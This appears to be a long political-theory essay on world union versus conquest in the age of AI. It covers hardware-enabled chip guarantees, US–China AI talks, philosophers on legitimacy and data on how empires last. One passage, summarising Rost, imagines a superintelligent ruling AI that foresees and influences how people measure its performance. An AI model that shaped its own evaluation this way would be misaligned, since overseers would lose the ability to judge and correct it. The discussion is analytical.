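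In *Uniting States* (2011), Joseph Parent asks why states would give up sovereignty when they could form an alliance instead. He studies the United States, Switzerland, the union of Sweden and Norway from 1814 to 1905, and Gran Colombia, which broke up around 1830. He finds that a voluntary union is an extreme form of alliance. Such a union needs an outside threat that is severe, likely to last and about equally dangerous to all the members. Leaders also need a crisis that helps them persuade the public and defeat their opponents. Voluntary unions are rare because these conditions rarely occur together.

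Four cases cannot establish a law, and it is debatable how voluntary they all were. Norway, for example, accepted union with Sweden in 1814 after a brief war between the two. But Riker and Parent both argue that an outside enemy matters. A world union would have none, so by their accounts it would have little reason to form.

Deudney's best evidence against them is the American case. *The Federalist* warned repeatedly that disunited states would fight one another and acquire standing armies, so part of the danger that union was meant to avert came from the member states. But it also warned of foreign powers, so we cannot tell from this case whether the states' fear of one another would have been enough to unite them.

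A state that leaves an agreement to limit AI may gain a lead while the others bear part of the risk, whereas leaving an alliance against an invader usually makes a state easier to invade. The danger of losing control of AI comes closest to meeting Parent's conditions, since it would last and might threaten everyone about equally. The danger that one country will use AI to dominate the rest threatens states very unequally and divides those that would have to unite.

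Nuclear weapons, the obvious precedent for AI, have threatened all the great powers for decades and have led to treaties, inspections and hotlines, but no union. Governments also agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and that agreement worked without a common government. These cases suggest that a shared technological danger can replace an enemy as a motive for regulation, but such a danger has never been enough to unite states.

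An AI disaster might change this by making the danger vivid, as crises did in the cases Parent describes. It might also lead each government to blame the other, especially if nobody could tell whether the AI had acted on orders.

### Whose union would it be?

Even states that wanted a union would ask who would run it. Craig calls Deudney's version a Pax Americana, an order in which the United States keeps the peace on its own terms. Deudney's own work with Ikenberry supports this reading, since it calls for American policy to aim at the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". If Russia and China refused to join because they expected American dominance, and the others went ahead, the union would face nuclear-armed outsiders and would need a foreign policy and a central command over its own weapons. It would then have the hierarchical institutions that Deudney wanted to leave out, while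 the world remained in anarchy.

Craig sees two ways to bring in the illiberal powers. The union's supporters could wait for them to become liberal, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that nuclear anarchy needs an urgent solution. Or the United States could gain the ability to destroy those powers' nuclear arsenals and then invite them to join. He considers this second strategy very dangerous, but the most logical one for anyone who wants an American-led order. The result would be the hierarchical world state that Deudney opposes. A decisive lead in AI would give the United States this option, and someone who sincerely wanted a liberal union might then support conquest as the quickest way to get one.

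Deudney can reply that no single state has to run the union. In a passage quoted by Craig, he describes an arms control regime so important that "all states, even the most capable, depend on it for their continued security". Such a regime would end anarchy without creating a state above the members. Its members might prevent a takeover as the Philadelphian system did, with equal votes, divided offices and arms kept partly in local hands. Slave and free states had deeply opposed institutions, yet they stayed in one union for decades because each group could block the other. By analogy, China could join a union without becoming liberal if it had a reliable veto over measures directed against it.

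This is the strongest answer in his texts, but the analogy has limits. Every American state already had an elected government, the Constitution guaranteed each a republican form of government, and most of their free citizens shared English laws and language. Virginia, the largest, had only about a fifth of the population, a far smaller share than the United States has of the world's AI computing power. The dispute that the vetoes contained for seventy years eventually destroyed the union.

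Craig asks whether Washington would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the regime. It obviously would not, so Deudney's plan would have to prevent anyone from dominating the regime. That may be more feasible now than when Craig described the United States as the only possible organiser, because China is close enough to it in AI to insist on designing the institutions jointly. Craig concludes that a world government must come from a compromise among the great powers and cannot be liberal by design.

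Current alliances around AI look more like the incomplete union he warns about. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, promised to protect sensitive AI technology and supplies, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles".

### From counting chips to limiting the authority

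An agreement on AI could be much narrower than a union, but it would still need some of the same protections. The most detailed mechanism so far is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could certify what the chip had done and prevent it from breaking agreed rules. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the report, which describes a technology that rival governments do not yet have.

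The members would first have to know where the chips are. Aarne and Petrie suggest a registry of chip factories, data centres and relevant chips, including those made without the new processor. Cameras and representatives of each bloc would monitor the factories. Testers would closely examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The chance would be about 95 per cent with 3,000 tampered devices, but only 0.1 per cent with one.

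Sampling would work fairly well against a secret training run, because that needs many chips, but it would do little to prevent the theft of a finished model, because one compromised device might be enough. The proposal therefore also relies on tamper-resistant packaging, random allocation of devices to customers and national intelligence services.

The count would also have to be very accurate, for the reason the Joint Chiefs gave about hidden bombs in 1946. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of them, 200,000 would be missing. That might be enough to put their owner ahead if everyone else had stopped.

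Once they can count the chips, the members can either limit what each of them develops or develop the most advanced systems together. Either way, they need shared control over the mechanism that enforces the rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a design for two blocs that distrust each other. Each would build its own version of the guarantee processor, every instruction would pass through both, and the device would lock if their answers differed. Neither bloc could then exploit a secret flaw in its own processor. The blocs could also put one protective casing inside another, with each side making one. The extra security might raise the overhead from 5 per cent of the cost of a chip to 10 per cent.

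Such a design might let either side shut down the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. If this stopped both sides' chips at once, both would be vulnerable, though the country that depended less on AI would have an advantage. A side that could stop only its rival's chips would have a weapon. Aarne and Petrie therefore reject letting one bloc alone design the guarantee processors for the other, but they think a similar exchange could work for the casings.

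Limits on AI training would not by themselves protect nuclear deterrence. A country could obey them and still use a permitted model to search satellite images for its rival's missile launchers. The members would also have to forbid preparations for a disarming strike and restrict missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed each side only a small defence so that both could still retaliate. The United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. In an AI agreement, six months could be most of the time by which the follower trails the leader, so the notice period would have to be longer, or the chips would have to keep enforcing the rules after a member gave notice.

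Members must respond to cheating before the cheat becomes powerful enough to ignore them. Suppose that a secret project is worth 100 to a government if it succeeds, and that the government loses 25 if others catch it in time. On average, the government gains by cheating unless the chance of being caught in time is above 80 per cent. If the penalty is 100, a chance above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. A trade embargo takes months to do damage, whereas a chip that needs regular permission to operate could stop within days. But that works only on chips covered by the permission system, so members would still need a way to deal with a hidden data centre, and a strike on one in a nuclear-armed country would carry the risks of any preventive attack.

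An authority that could switch off most of the world's advanced chips would itself be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers to agree on any new rule and making rules expire after a set time. They also propose a baseline set of rules that would serve as both a fallback and a bill of rights. If the approvers deadlocked, the chips could return to the baseline, so no faction could gain unlimited control by blocking a renewal. The two-year limit on American army funding had a similar purpose. The authority would be weaker still if it owned no large stock of chips, just as the Swiss federation of 1848 had no standing army.

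These devices can make an existing balance of power easier to monitor, but they cannot create one. None of them would last if one member controlled the factories and could replace the approved chips before inspectors noticed.

### A joint project or a treaty

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought proposed a model for developing AGI jointly. Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States led it and at first held about 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from other members. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Partners gained access to a technology they could not easily have built alone, and the United States gained their money and cooperation.

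In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. The coalition would monitor groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At a typical rate of use, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit. The treaty would also restrict research that could make the limit obsolete.

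| | Joint project on the Intelsat model | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Members build it together | Members stop building it |
| Leading members | The United States, with partners | The United States and China |
| Control | Members vote, with unequal weights | Governments keep their own AI within common limits |
| Main weakness | Excluded powers may race or sabotage it | Hidden chips and better algorithms may defeat the limits |

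The joint project could tolerate some cheating because its own AI would stay ahead of a small secret effort. The treaty could tolerate less. In 100 days, the 200,000 missing chips in the earlier example could do about 700 times the training the treaty permits, if each matched an H100. The treaty's advantage is that nobody builds a superintelligence, so nobody has to decide who will control it.

Intelsat also illustrates Craig's objection. The Soviet Union stayed outside and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Rival satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but rival AGI projects could not if either might give its owners a decisive advantage. An American-led project would then look to China much like an American one. Including China would remove that problem but would require the United States to share its most valuable technology with its main rival. MIRI's treaty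 would require less trust from the two governments, but they would have to give up the economic and military benefits of more advanced AI. Whether the treaty would protect against a decisive advantage better or worse than a joint project depends on how reliably chips can be counted.

### The US–China dialogue

Diplomacy between the two leading AI powers is at a much earlier stage. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At their summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super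 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The two governments then set the next session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from shortly before that date. It is unclear whether the session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

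The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure. It would be more useful if the governments specified what counts as an incident and who answers the call, which an investor asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. That could help them agree on what is dangerous, but it would not let either check what the other was building.

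Neither side has stopped competing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's remark in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Whatever his motive, Xi's position leaves room for negotiating common rules.

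Talks of this kind and arms control are both far from a union. In 1787 the American states gave up the right to make treaties and accepted a common legislature that could tax their citizens. The United States and China have so far agreed only to warn each other and to keep talking, and each still decides alone what AI it will build. Even MIRI's treaty would leave them as two nuclear powers with no government above them, each free to withdraw.

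## Whether conquest or consent can make a world government legitimate

Some people might obey a world government that kept the peace because they thought it had a right to rule, and others because they feared its drones. Whether such a government is legitimate depends partly on what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two meanings. Max Weber called a government legitimate if its subjects believe in its authority, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its laws. Many philosophers instead mean that a government has a right to rule, which it can lack even if everyone thinks it has one.

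A government is easier to run when people believe it is legitimate, and a conqueror can cultivate that belief more easily than he can obtain the right to rule. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether people who submit to a conqueror owe him obedience, and their arguments apply to states that sign away their independence under threat.

### Promises made out of fear

Hobbes (1651), in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, argued that a promise to obey a government can bind even when it is made out of fear. People who found a government by agreement fear one another, and people who submit to a conqueror fear him. Anyone who says that fear cancels a promise must therefore say that nobody owes obedience to any government. For Hobbes, a conqueror gains the right to rule when the defeated promise to obey in return for their lives and bodily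 liberty, not through victory itself. A captive in chains has made no such promise and may justly kill his master to escape.

This is a serious challenge to Deudney's distinction between union and conquest, because states would also join his union out of fear, in this case of nuclear war. Hobbes also thought that when a group is plainly too weak to defend itself, each member may save himself by fleeing or surrendering. If a decisive strategic advantage made all other states that weak, their citizens could transfer their obedience to the victor without wronging their old governments.

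But Hobbes gives the sovereign absolute power. Subjects can't accuse him of injuring them, and he alone judges what peace requires. A king who rules one nation by agreement and another by conquest has the same rights over both, so he has no reason to demand more from the conquered. Conquered foreigners would become equal to the victor's own citizens, but only because neither group would have any protection against the ruler.

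John Locke took the opposite view in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that an unjust conqueror, crowned or not, has no more right to rule than a robber has to a house whose owner signed it away at knifepoint. Locke thought that submitting under threat doesn't transfer any right, just as a man who hands his purse to a thief hasn't given it away.

Locke also limits what a state may do after winning a just war, and the leading state would probably claim that its war was just. Suppose that state B bombs state A's data centres without good cause and then loses the war. On Locke's account, A may punish the people who took part and collect compensation. It may not govern the rest of the population, who never gave their rulers the power to start an unjust war, and it has no claim on their children. A also could not keep the country as compensation, because Locke reckoned that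 a war rarely destroys more than a year or two of a country's produce, and permanent ownership of the land is worth far more. The descendants of a conquered people may throw off the government imposed on them until they freely accept one.

The robber example suggests answering Hobbes by asking who caused the fear. A captain who accepts a tow in a storm has little choice, but the tug's owner did not cause the storm, whereas a pirate who takes money to spare a ship created the danger himself. In Deudney's union, every member helps to create the danger and accepts restraints to reduce it. In an unequal union, B accepts the union to escape a danger that A created, and A keeps its weapons.

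### Governments that began in force

If Locke is right, very few governments have a right to rule. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), pointed out that almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation. He noted that even in the English Revolution of 1688, which admirers of consent were proud of, a majority among about 700 people decided who would wear the crown for nearly ten million. In Athens, he thought, less than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws had ever voted on them. He called consent the best foundation for government but said it had very seldom existed.

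Hume argued that people have a duty to obey government because society could not survive without magistrates, and magistrates could do nothing if people ignored them. He thought that tracing this duty to a promise adds nothing, because the duty to keep promises also rests on society's needs. He also observed that, over time, a nation comes to regard a conqueror's family as its lawful rulers.

Usefulness explains why people should obey an established government, but it doesn't entitle anyone to set one up by force. This applies even if, as a defender of world conquest could say, a government that prevents nuclear war is the most useful one imaginable. Hume himself wrote that no individual is entitled to make violent innovations. A state that A is about to conquer usually has magistrates already, so A would have to show that order within each country is no longer enough. Deudney claims that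 nuclear weapons have made it insufficient, but Waltz rejected that claim.

Hume also attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language is in much the same position. Everyone would be in that position under a world government, because there would be no other country to move to.

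This is also a problem for a union that states join freely, because the founders' grandchildren would live under it without having consented and could not move away. A fair founding therefore can't make a world government legitimate for ever. The people living under it also need some control over what it does.

### Choosing a constitution

While New York was deciding whether to accept the American Constitution, Alexander Hamilton (1787), in *The Federalist 1*, asked whether societies could create good government "from reflection and choice" or would always depend on "accident and force". He expected some state officials to oppose the union because it would reduce their power, and he thought ambition and party spirit affected both sides. He refused to discuss his own motives, but promised that his arguments would be "open to all". By this standard, people choose a government, even with mixed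 motives, if they decide after a debate that anyone can follow and answer.

The American founding met the standard only in part. Most adults could not vote. Rhode Island's voters rejected the Constitution in 1788, in a referendum that its supporters boycotted. A convention then accepted it in May 1790 by 34 votes to 32, days after the United States Senate had passed a bill to cut off the state's trade. The union had put economic pressure on Rhode Island but had not threatened to invade. Rhode Island joined with two senators, like every other state.

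Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), applied similar principles to relations between states. He regarded a state as a society of people, which no other state may acquire by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. He also ruled out using force to change another state's constitution. Winning a war doesn't show who was right, because each state judges its own case.

Kant thought individuals had a duty to leave the state of nature and live under common laws. He did not think anyone had the right to force states to do the same, since they already have laws of their own. He proposed a league that would protect its members' freedom without ruling them. One powerful republic might form its centre, and others could join gradually. He accepted that in theory states ought to form a world republic, but he proposed the league as a substitute because they did not want one. He preferred separate states,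 even without a league, to a universal monarchy, because he expected laws to weaken as a government's territory grew.

Kant's league would avoid conquest, but its members could not make one another obey. That may have been tolerable in 1795, when no state could hide a weapon able to destroy a city. If the Joint Chiefs were right in 1946 that 99 per cent compliance is not enough, a common authority needs some power to compel obedience. Its legitimacy would then depend on who controls that power.

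### Why a kind ruler can still dominate

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated when they are subject to power that its holder can use at will. A slave with a kind master may do almost anything he likes, but he is not free, because he depends on the master staying kind. Laws can coerce people without dominating them if those people share equal control over whoever makes the laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit also separates justice from legitimacy. A government could give all its citizens a just social order and still be illegitimate if it imposed that order in the wrong way.

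A benevolent hegemon fails Pettit's test for the same reason the kind master does. It might cure diseases, share its wealth and leave every other country's laws alone, but those countries would govern themselves only as long as it let them. Their ministers would have to consider how the hegemon might view each decision, even if it had never made a threat.

One could object that this standard condemns the world as it is, since strong states have always been able to hurt weak ones. Domination is a matter of degree, though, and depends on what restrains the stronger state. The United States could invade Canada, but it would lose allies and trade, and would face resistance from Canadians and many of its own citizens. A decisive advantage in AI would increase domination by weakening these restraints.

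### Three tests for an unequal union

In the earlier bargain, state A took 70 and left state B 20, which B accepted because it expected to do worse in a war. The union could pass one test of legitimacy and fail another, because it is a separate question whether B's government had a tolerable alternative, whether it had a share in decisions, and whether it could contest those decisions or leave.

B would have preferred continued anarchy, but A's threat to attack had ruled that out and left B no tolerable alternative. Two equal states are under the same pressure as each other to agree, and either can hold out for better terms. That remains true even if nuclear anarchy is intolerable, as Deudney believes, and equal states arguably have no real choice either.

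The figure of 20 measures what B receives, not whether B has a share in decisions. A could pay B generously but give it no vote, and B would then live comfortably only as long as A allowed it. Or B could receive less money but hold a veto over any use of force against a member, which would protect it better from domination. Votes don't have to be equal, since a country with more people has some claim to more of them, but A's ability to destroy B's cities doesn't entitle it to extra votes.

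The ability to contest decisions is the hardest requirement to meet. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit requires that people's control over their government not depend on the government's willingness to tolerate it. A has some reason to respect B's votes while B can still retaliate, but once B has disarmed, A can ignore its protests in the assembly. A right to leave would help, but a union created to control dangerous AI could hardly let a member leave and start building it. The union would need other protections, such as a court that could suspend its decisions and armed forces that no single member could command.

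A union that began under threat could gain legitimacy if the state that made the threat later gave the threatened state irrevocable control. A union that states joined freely could lose legitimacy if one member's AI grew so fast that the others' vetoes no longer restrained that member.

### The case for hegemony

Supporters of hegemony can argue that Deudney's union might also lack consent, because the people of a country have not agreed to anything when their unelected government signs a treaty. Kant recognised this problem and wanted every state to become a republic.

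A union might also protect dictators from their own subjects. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they would act together against revolutions, and the next year Austrian troops overthrew a constitutional government in Naples. Elected governments can make similar bargains. The American Constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery.

Leaving autocracies out of a union would not help their subjects either. Craig observes that if China violated its citizens' rights or Russia invaded the Baltic states, a liberal union without them would have to accept it or go to war. Some philosophers hold that a government is legitimate if it meets a minimum standard of justice. On their view, a hegemon that protected basic rights could have a better claim to rule than the dictators it replaced.

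The danger of human extinction provides a more urgent argument. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, somebody would have done it. He hypothesises that continued invention will eventually produce a technology that is almost certain to devastate civilisation, unless governments can police everyone closely and states can reliably act together.

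Bostrom does not recommend conquest, and he warns that a tyrant could use the same surveillance. But someone who accepted his hypothesis and thought states would never agree to the policing might want one state to impose it on all the others.

This argument can look persuasive, as an invented example shows. Suppose conquest has a 20 per cent chance of provoking retaliation that kills 500 million people, an average of 100 million deaths. Suppose it also lowers the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, the lower risk saves 640 million lives on average, and counting future generations would make the benefit far larger.

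### Who decides that force is necessary

If conquest lowered the chance of extinction only from 10 to 9 per cent, it would save 80 million lives on average, fewer than it would kill. Counting future generations could again tip the balance in favour of conquest, but it would also let a government justify almost any war by claiming a tiny reduction in risk. Nobody can estimate such risks to within one percentage point, and the government making the estimate would have a motive to exaggerate the reduction, because it would gain an empire. Kant's complaint that each state judges its own case applies especially strongly here.

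The estimate would also have to include the risk that the hegemon loses control of its own AI. A government that had refused to negotiate could not honestly say that force was the only way.

The argument about autocracies shows that a dictator's signature may not bind his people, but it doesn't show that anyone else has the authority to rule them. People in China did not elect the United States Congress any more than they elected their own government. An American president who ruled them would depend on American voters, who might reward him for moving risks and burdens abroad. Locke thought that when a conquered people's old government is gone, they are free to set up a new one. A state that overthrew a dictator to liberate his subjects would therefore have to hold elections and accept the result, even if the new government refused to join its union.

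Necessity can also justify emergency action without justifying permanent rule. Neighbours may break down a door to put out a fire, but that does not entitle them to occupy the house. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the example of the Roman dictator, who held full authority during an emergency for at most six months. His task was to preserve the constitution without altering it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. This restraint depended on a society that could punish a dictator who stayed on. Sulla later held the office with no time limit, and in 44 BC Caesar took it for life.

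As long as chips and knowledge remained, somebody could try to build the forbidden AI system again, so the hegemon could claim that the emergency never ended. But even if the world needs permanent control over AI, that doesn't justify leaving it permanently with the state that acted first. That state could stop the dangerous project and then hand control to an authority that other states helped to run, as the United States offered to do with atomic energy in 1946. Its promise to do so would be easier to believe if it published the terms before it had the advantage, although it could still break the promise afterward.

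Limited powers also tend to grow. Rost describes how this could happen to a very capable authority even if it began with a narrow mandate. Governments might give it more work because it did its first job well. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards. It could also find connections between its own field and others, since few problems belong to only one field. Strict constitutional limits, rules written before a crisis and an independent court could slow this growth.

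### Approval that the ruler can shape

A violent beginning may matter less if people later come to approve of the government. American occupation officials drafted most of Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946. After Japan regained its independence in 1952, its parliament and voters had the power to amend the text but left it unchanged for more than seventy years. Their acceptance is evidence of approval because they had free elections and a free press.

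A population's silence is weak evidence of consent. Hume imagined a usurper who ruled for ten or twelve years with such well-placed garrisons that nobody rebelled or even complained. He denied that the people had consented, since they might hate the man and obey because they had to. He also noticed that a usurper's own helpers may want him gone but stay loyal because they don't know one another's intentions. AI surveillance could keep a whole population similarly ignorant by detecting discontented people before they found each other.

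AI might also make people sincerely approve of a hegemon's rule. The hegemon's systems could teach children, select the news and argue privately with each doubter. On Weber's account, the resulting government would be legitimate because its subjects would believe it was. But the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed the principle that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

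Taken strictly, Williams's principle might condemn every government that runs schools. Hamilton's standard helps separate education from manipulation, because opponents can answer an argument made in public. They would have no such chance if a system told each person something different in private. Later approval would mean more if people could use news and AI that the hegemon did not supply, vote in secret, and vote its officials out of office.

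People might instead judge the hegemon by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People have good reason to stay alive, so a hegemon that prevented extinction might be legitimate on this view. But its success would be hard to confirm. If it claimed to have removed a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, twenty safe years would be only weak evidence for the claim. The chance of twenty safe years without the hegemon would have been about 82 per cent, so someone who first gave the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true should raise that to only about 55 per cent.

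The problem is worse if the ruler is much more capable than the people judging it. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI that has limited constitutional powers and is trying to do its job. It could foresee and influence how people measure its performance, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were good. Rost argues that theories of legitimacy have always assumed that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds, and that several safeguards fail together when this assumption is false. Legislators can question and replace a central bank's governors even if the bank explains its decisions badly, but they could do neither effectively if they were unable to judge the bank's work for themselves.

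Rost concludes that better institutions might limit such an AI's scope and prepare for its failure, but that two other problems need new political theory. One is how a ruler could justify its decisions to people who can't follow its reasoning. The other is what it would mean to contest the decisions of a ruler that will always outperform its subjects. Republican theorists usually propose institutional reforms in response to domination, but these may not help if the difference in ability is itself the source. The argument is conceptual, and Rost admits that better tools for interpreting AI might partly solve the problem of justification.

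A hegemonic state only partly resembles Rost's AI. Its officials would be human, so other people could understand their reasons unless the officials kept them secret or followed AI advice they did not understand themselves. Their superior ability would come mainly from their AI, and the hegemon could reduce the gap by giving other states copies of its best models. Those states could use the copies to check the hegemon's claims about danger and prepare their own case against its decisions, provided they could confirm that the copies had not been secretly designed to favour their maker. But the copies would also help those states catch up, so a hegemon determined to stay ahead for ever would have to deny them the means of checking its claims.

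## How long imposed and agreed orders last

A hegemon that tried to stay ahead permanently would be attempting something no empire has done. Taagepera, a political scientist who compiled the sizes and dates of empires, notes that few states of any kind have lasted a thousand years.

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) analyzes Taagepera's data on 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifetimes followed an exponential distribution, as we would expect if every empire ran the same risk of collapse each year, whatever its age.

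If the yearly risk is constant and the mean lifetime is m years, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−t/m). With a mean of 220 years, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is e^(−4.5), or about 1 per cent. Cutting the yearly risk to a tenth would raise the mean to 2,200 years and the chance of lasting 1,000 years to about 63 per cent.

A larger study, Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), found a somewhat longer mean of 298 years, with a median of 210, across 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their lifespans again followed an exponential pattern. With that pattern and mean, about six of the 168 would be expected to last more than 1,000 years, and at least five did, including Elam in ancient Iran and the Republic of Venice.

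It is less certain that the risk is constant. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a state ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. The study covered 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, enough to detect a change that might not show up in Arbesman's 41 empires. If the finding is right, a world government could still become more fragile after a quiet first century.

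The figures also depend on what counts as an ending. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires count as one, but each Chinese dynasty counts separately, although emperors ruled in China, with interruptions, from 221 BC to 1911. A new ruling family might change very little for the subjects of a world empire.

### Victory and settlement in civil wars

Ciliberti defines an empire as one polity ruling others, which excludes federal states, so his averages can't show whether orders made by conquest or by agreement last longer. Civil wars allow a closer comparison because they can end in victory or in a negotiated settlement, and either way the former enemies usually have to live under one government.

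*Ending Civil Wars* (Toft 2010) assembled data on 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007. The table shows how often those that had ended broke out again.

| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that broke out again |
|---|---|---|
| Government victory | 48 | 8 (17%) |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 (6%) |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 (31%) |

Of the wars that ended in either kind of victory, 12 per cent resumed, so this evidence favours victory over agreement. The raw difference depends on very few wars. If two more settlements had held, only 13 per cent of settled wars would have resumed. Toft found a larger difference after allowing for how intense each war was and what it was about. When she also allowed for national income, the effect of settlement was no longer statistically significant, but she had no income data for more than half of the wars.

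The wars that ended in settlement had also lasted longer, 173 months on average, compared with 66 for those that ended in victory. Many of the long wars probably ended in settlement because neither side could win, so both armies were still able to fight afterwards. Some of the renewed fighting may therefore have been due to the balance of forces and likely under any terms.

The political scientist Robert Harrison Wagner argued that victory lasts because it destroys the loser's organisation, while a settlement leaves both sides able to go back to war. Roy Licklider tested this claim in 1995 on 91 civil wars since 1945 and found support only in wars over identity, such as ethnicity or religion. He also found that genocide was more likely after a victory, so a victor may secure peace by killing the people who might have rebelled.

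According to *Civil War Termination* (2013), settlement talks often break down over mutual disarmament, merging the armies or sharing political power. It also reports Barbara Walter's view that civil wars almost never end in a settlement unless a strong outside power guarantees it. States joining a world union would face the same difficulty over disarmament, with no outside power to help them. The union would have to punish violations itself, but Toft adds that negotiators tend to stress the benefits of cooperating and neglect the punishment for breaking the agreement.

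### Governments installed from abroad

A hegemon that ruled through clients would do everywhere what great powers have often done in single countries. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Downes examines about 120 cases between 1816 and 2011 in which a foreign power removed another country's leader or government. According to the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which he co-directs, Downes finds that such interventions make civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and don't reduce the risk of conflict between the two countries. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reports that the most common method, replacing one leader with another, is also the one most likely to fail.

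Downes gives two reasons. An invasion can break up the defeated army, whose soldiers then take their weapons and start an insurgency. The new leader also has to satisfy both a foreign patron and the local population, and pleasing one often angers the other. This helps explain an earlier finding by Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, that imposed regime change damages relations with the intervening state more often than it improves them.

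Some imposed orders have succeeded. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, cites Germany, Japan and Italy after the Second World War, and contrasts them with Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, where removing the old government was easy and replacing it was hard. West Germany and Japan already had industry and experienced officials, and both had reason to want American protection from the Soviet Union. A world hegemon could not offer its subjects such protection, because they would have no outside enemy.

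Great powers may also choose targets that were already unstable, which would make intervention look worse than it is. Downes tries to correct for this by comparing the targets with similar countries that escaped intervention. A review on H-Diplo, discussing related work by Downes and Jonathan Monten, points to a bias in the other direction. Their sample leaves out attempts that failed to install a new government, and including them might make the results worse. This matters less for a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which would rarely fail to remove a government and would face its difficulties afterwards.

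### Federations that broke up

In *Why Federations Fail* (1968), Thomas Franck and his co-authors studied four attempts at federation among British colonies or former colonies: the West Indies, Central Africa, East Africa, and Malaysia with Singapore. The East African federation never formed, Singapore left Malaysia after less than two years, and the other two collapsed within a decade or so. Franck concluded that a common language or the prospect of economic gain was not enough for a federation to succeed. He found that in all four cases, leaders and the public in the member territories did not value the federation for its own sake.

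The West Indies Federation began in 1958 with about half its population in Jamaica. Jamaicans voted to leave in 1961, and the federation dissolved the next year. A world union would face the same problem if China or the United States left.

These failures are imperfect evidence about union by consent. Britain promoted several of the federations, and created the Central African Federation in 1953 against the wishes of most Africans living there. Franck also studied only failures, so his cases cannot show how often unions fail. The federations of Switzerland, Canada and Australia have all lasted more than a century.

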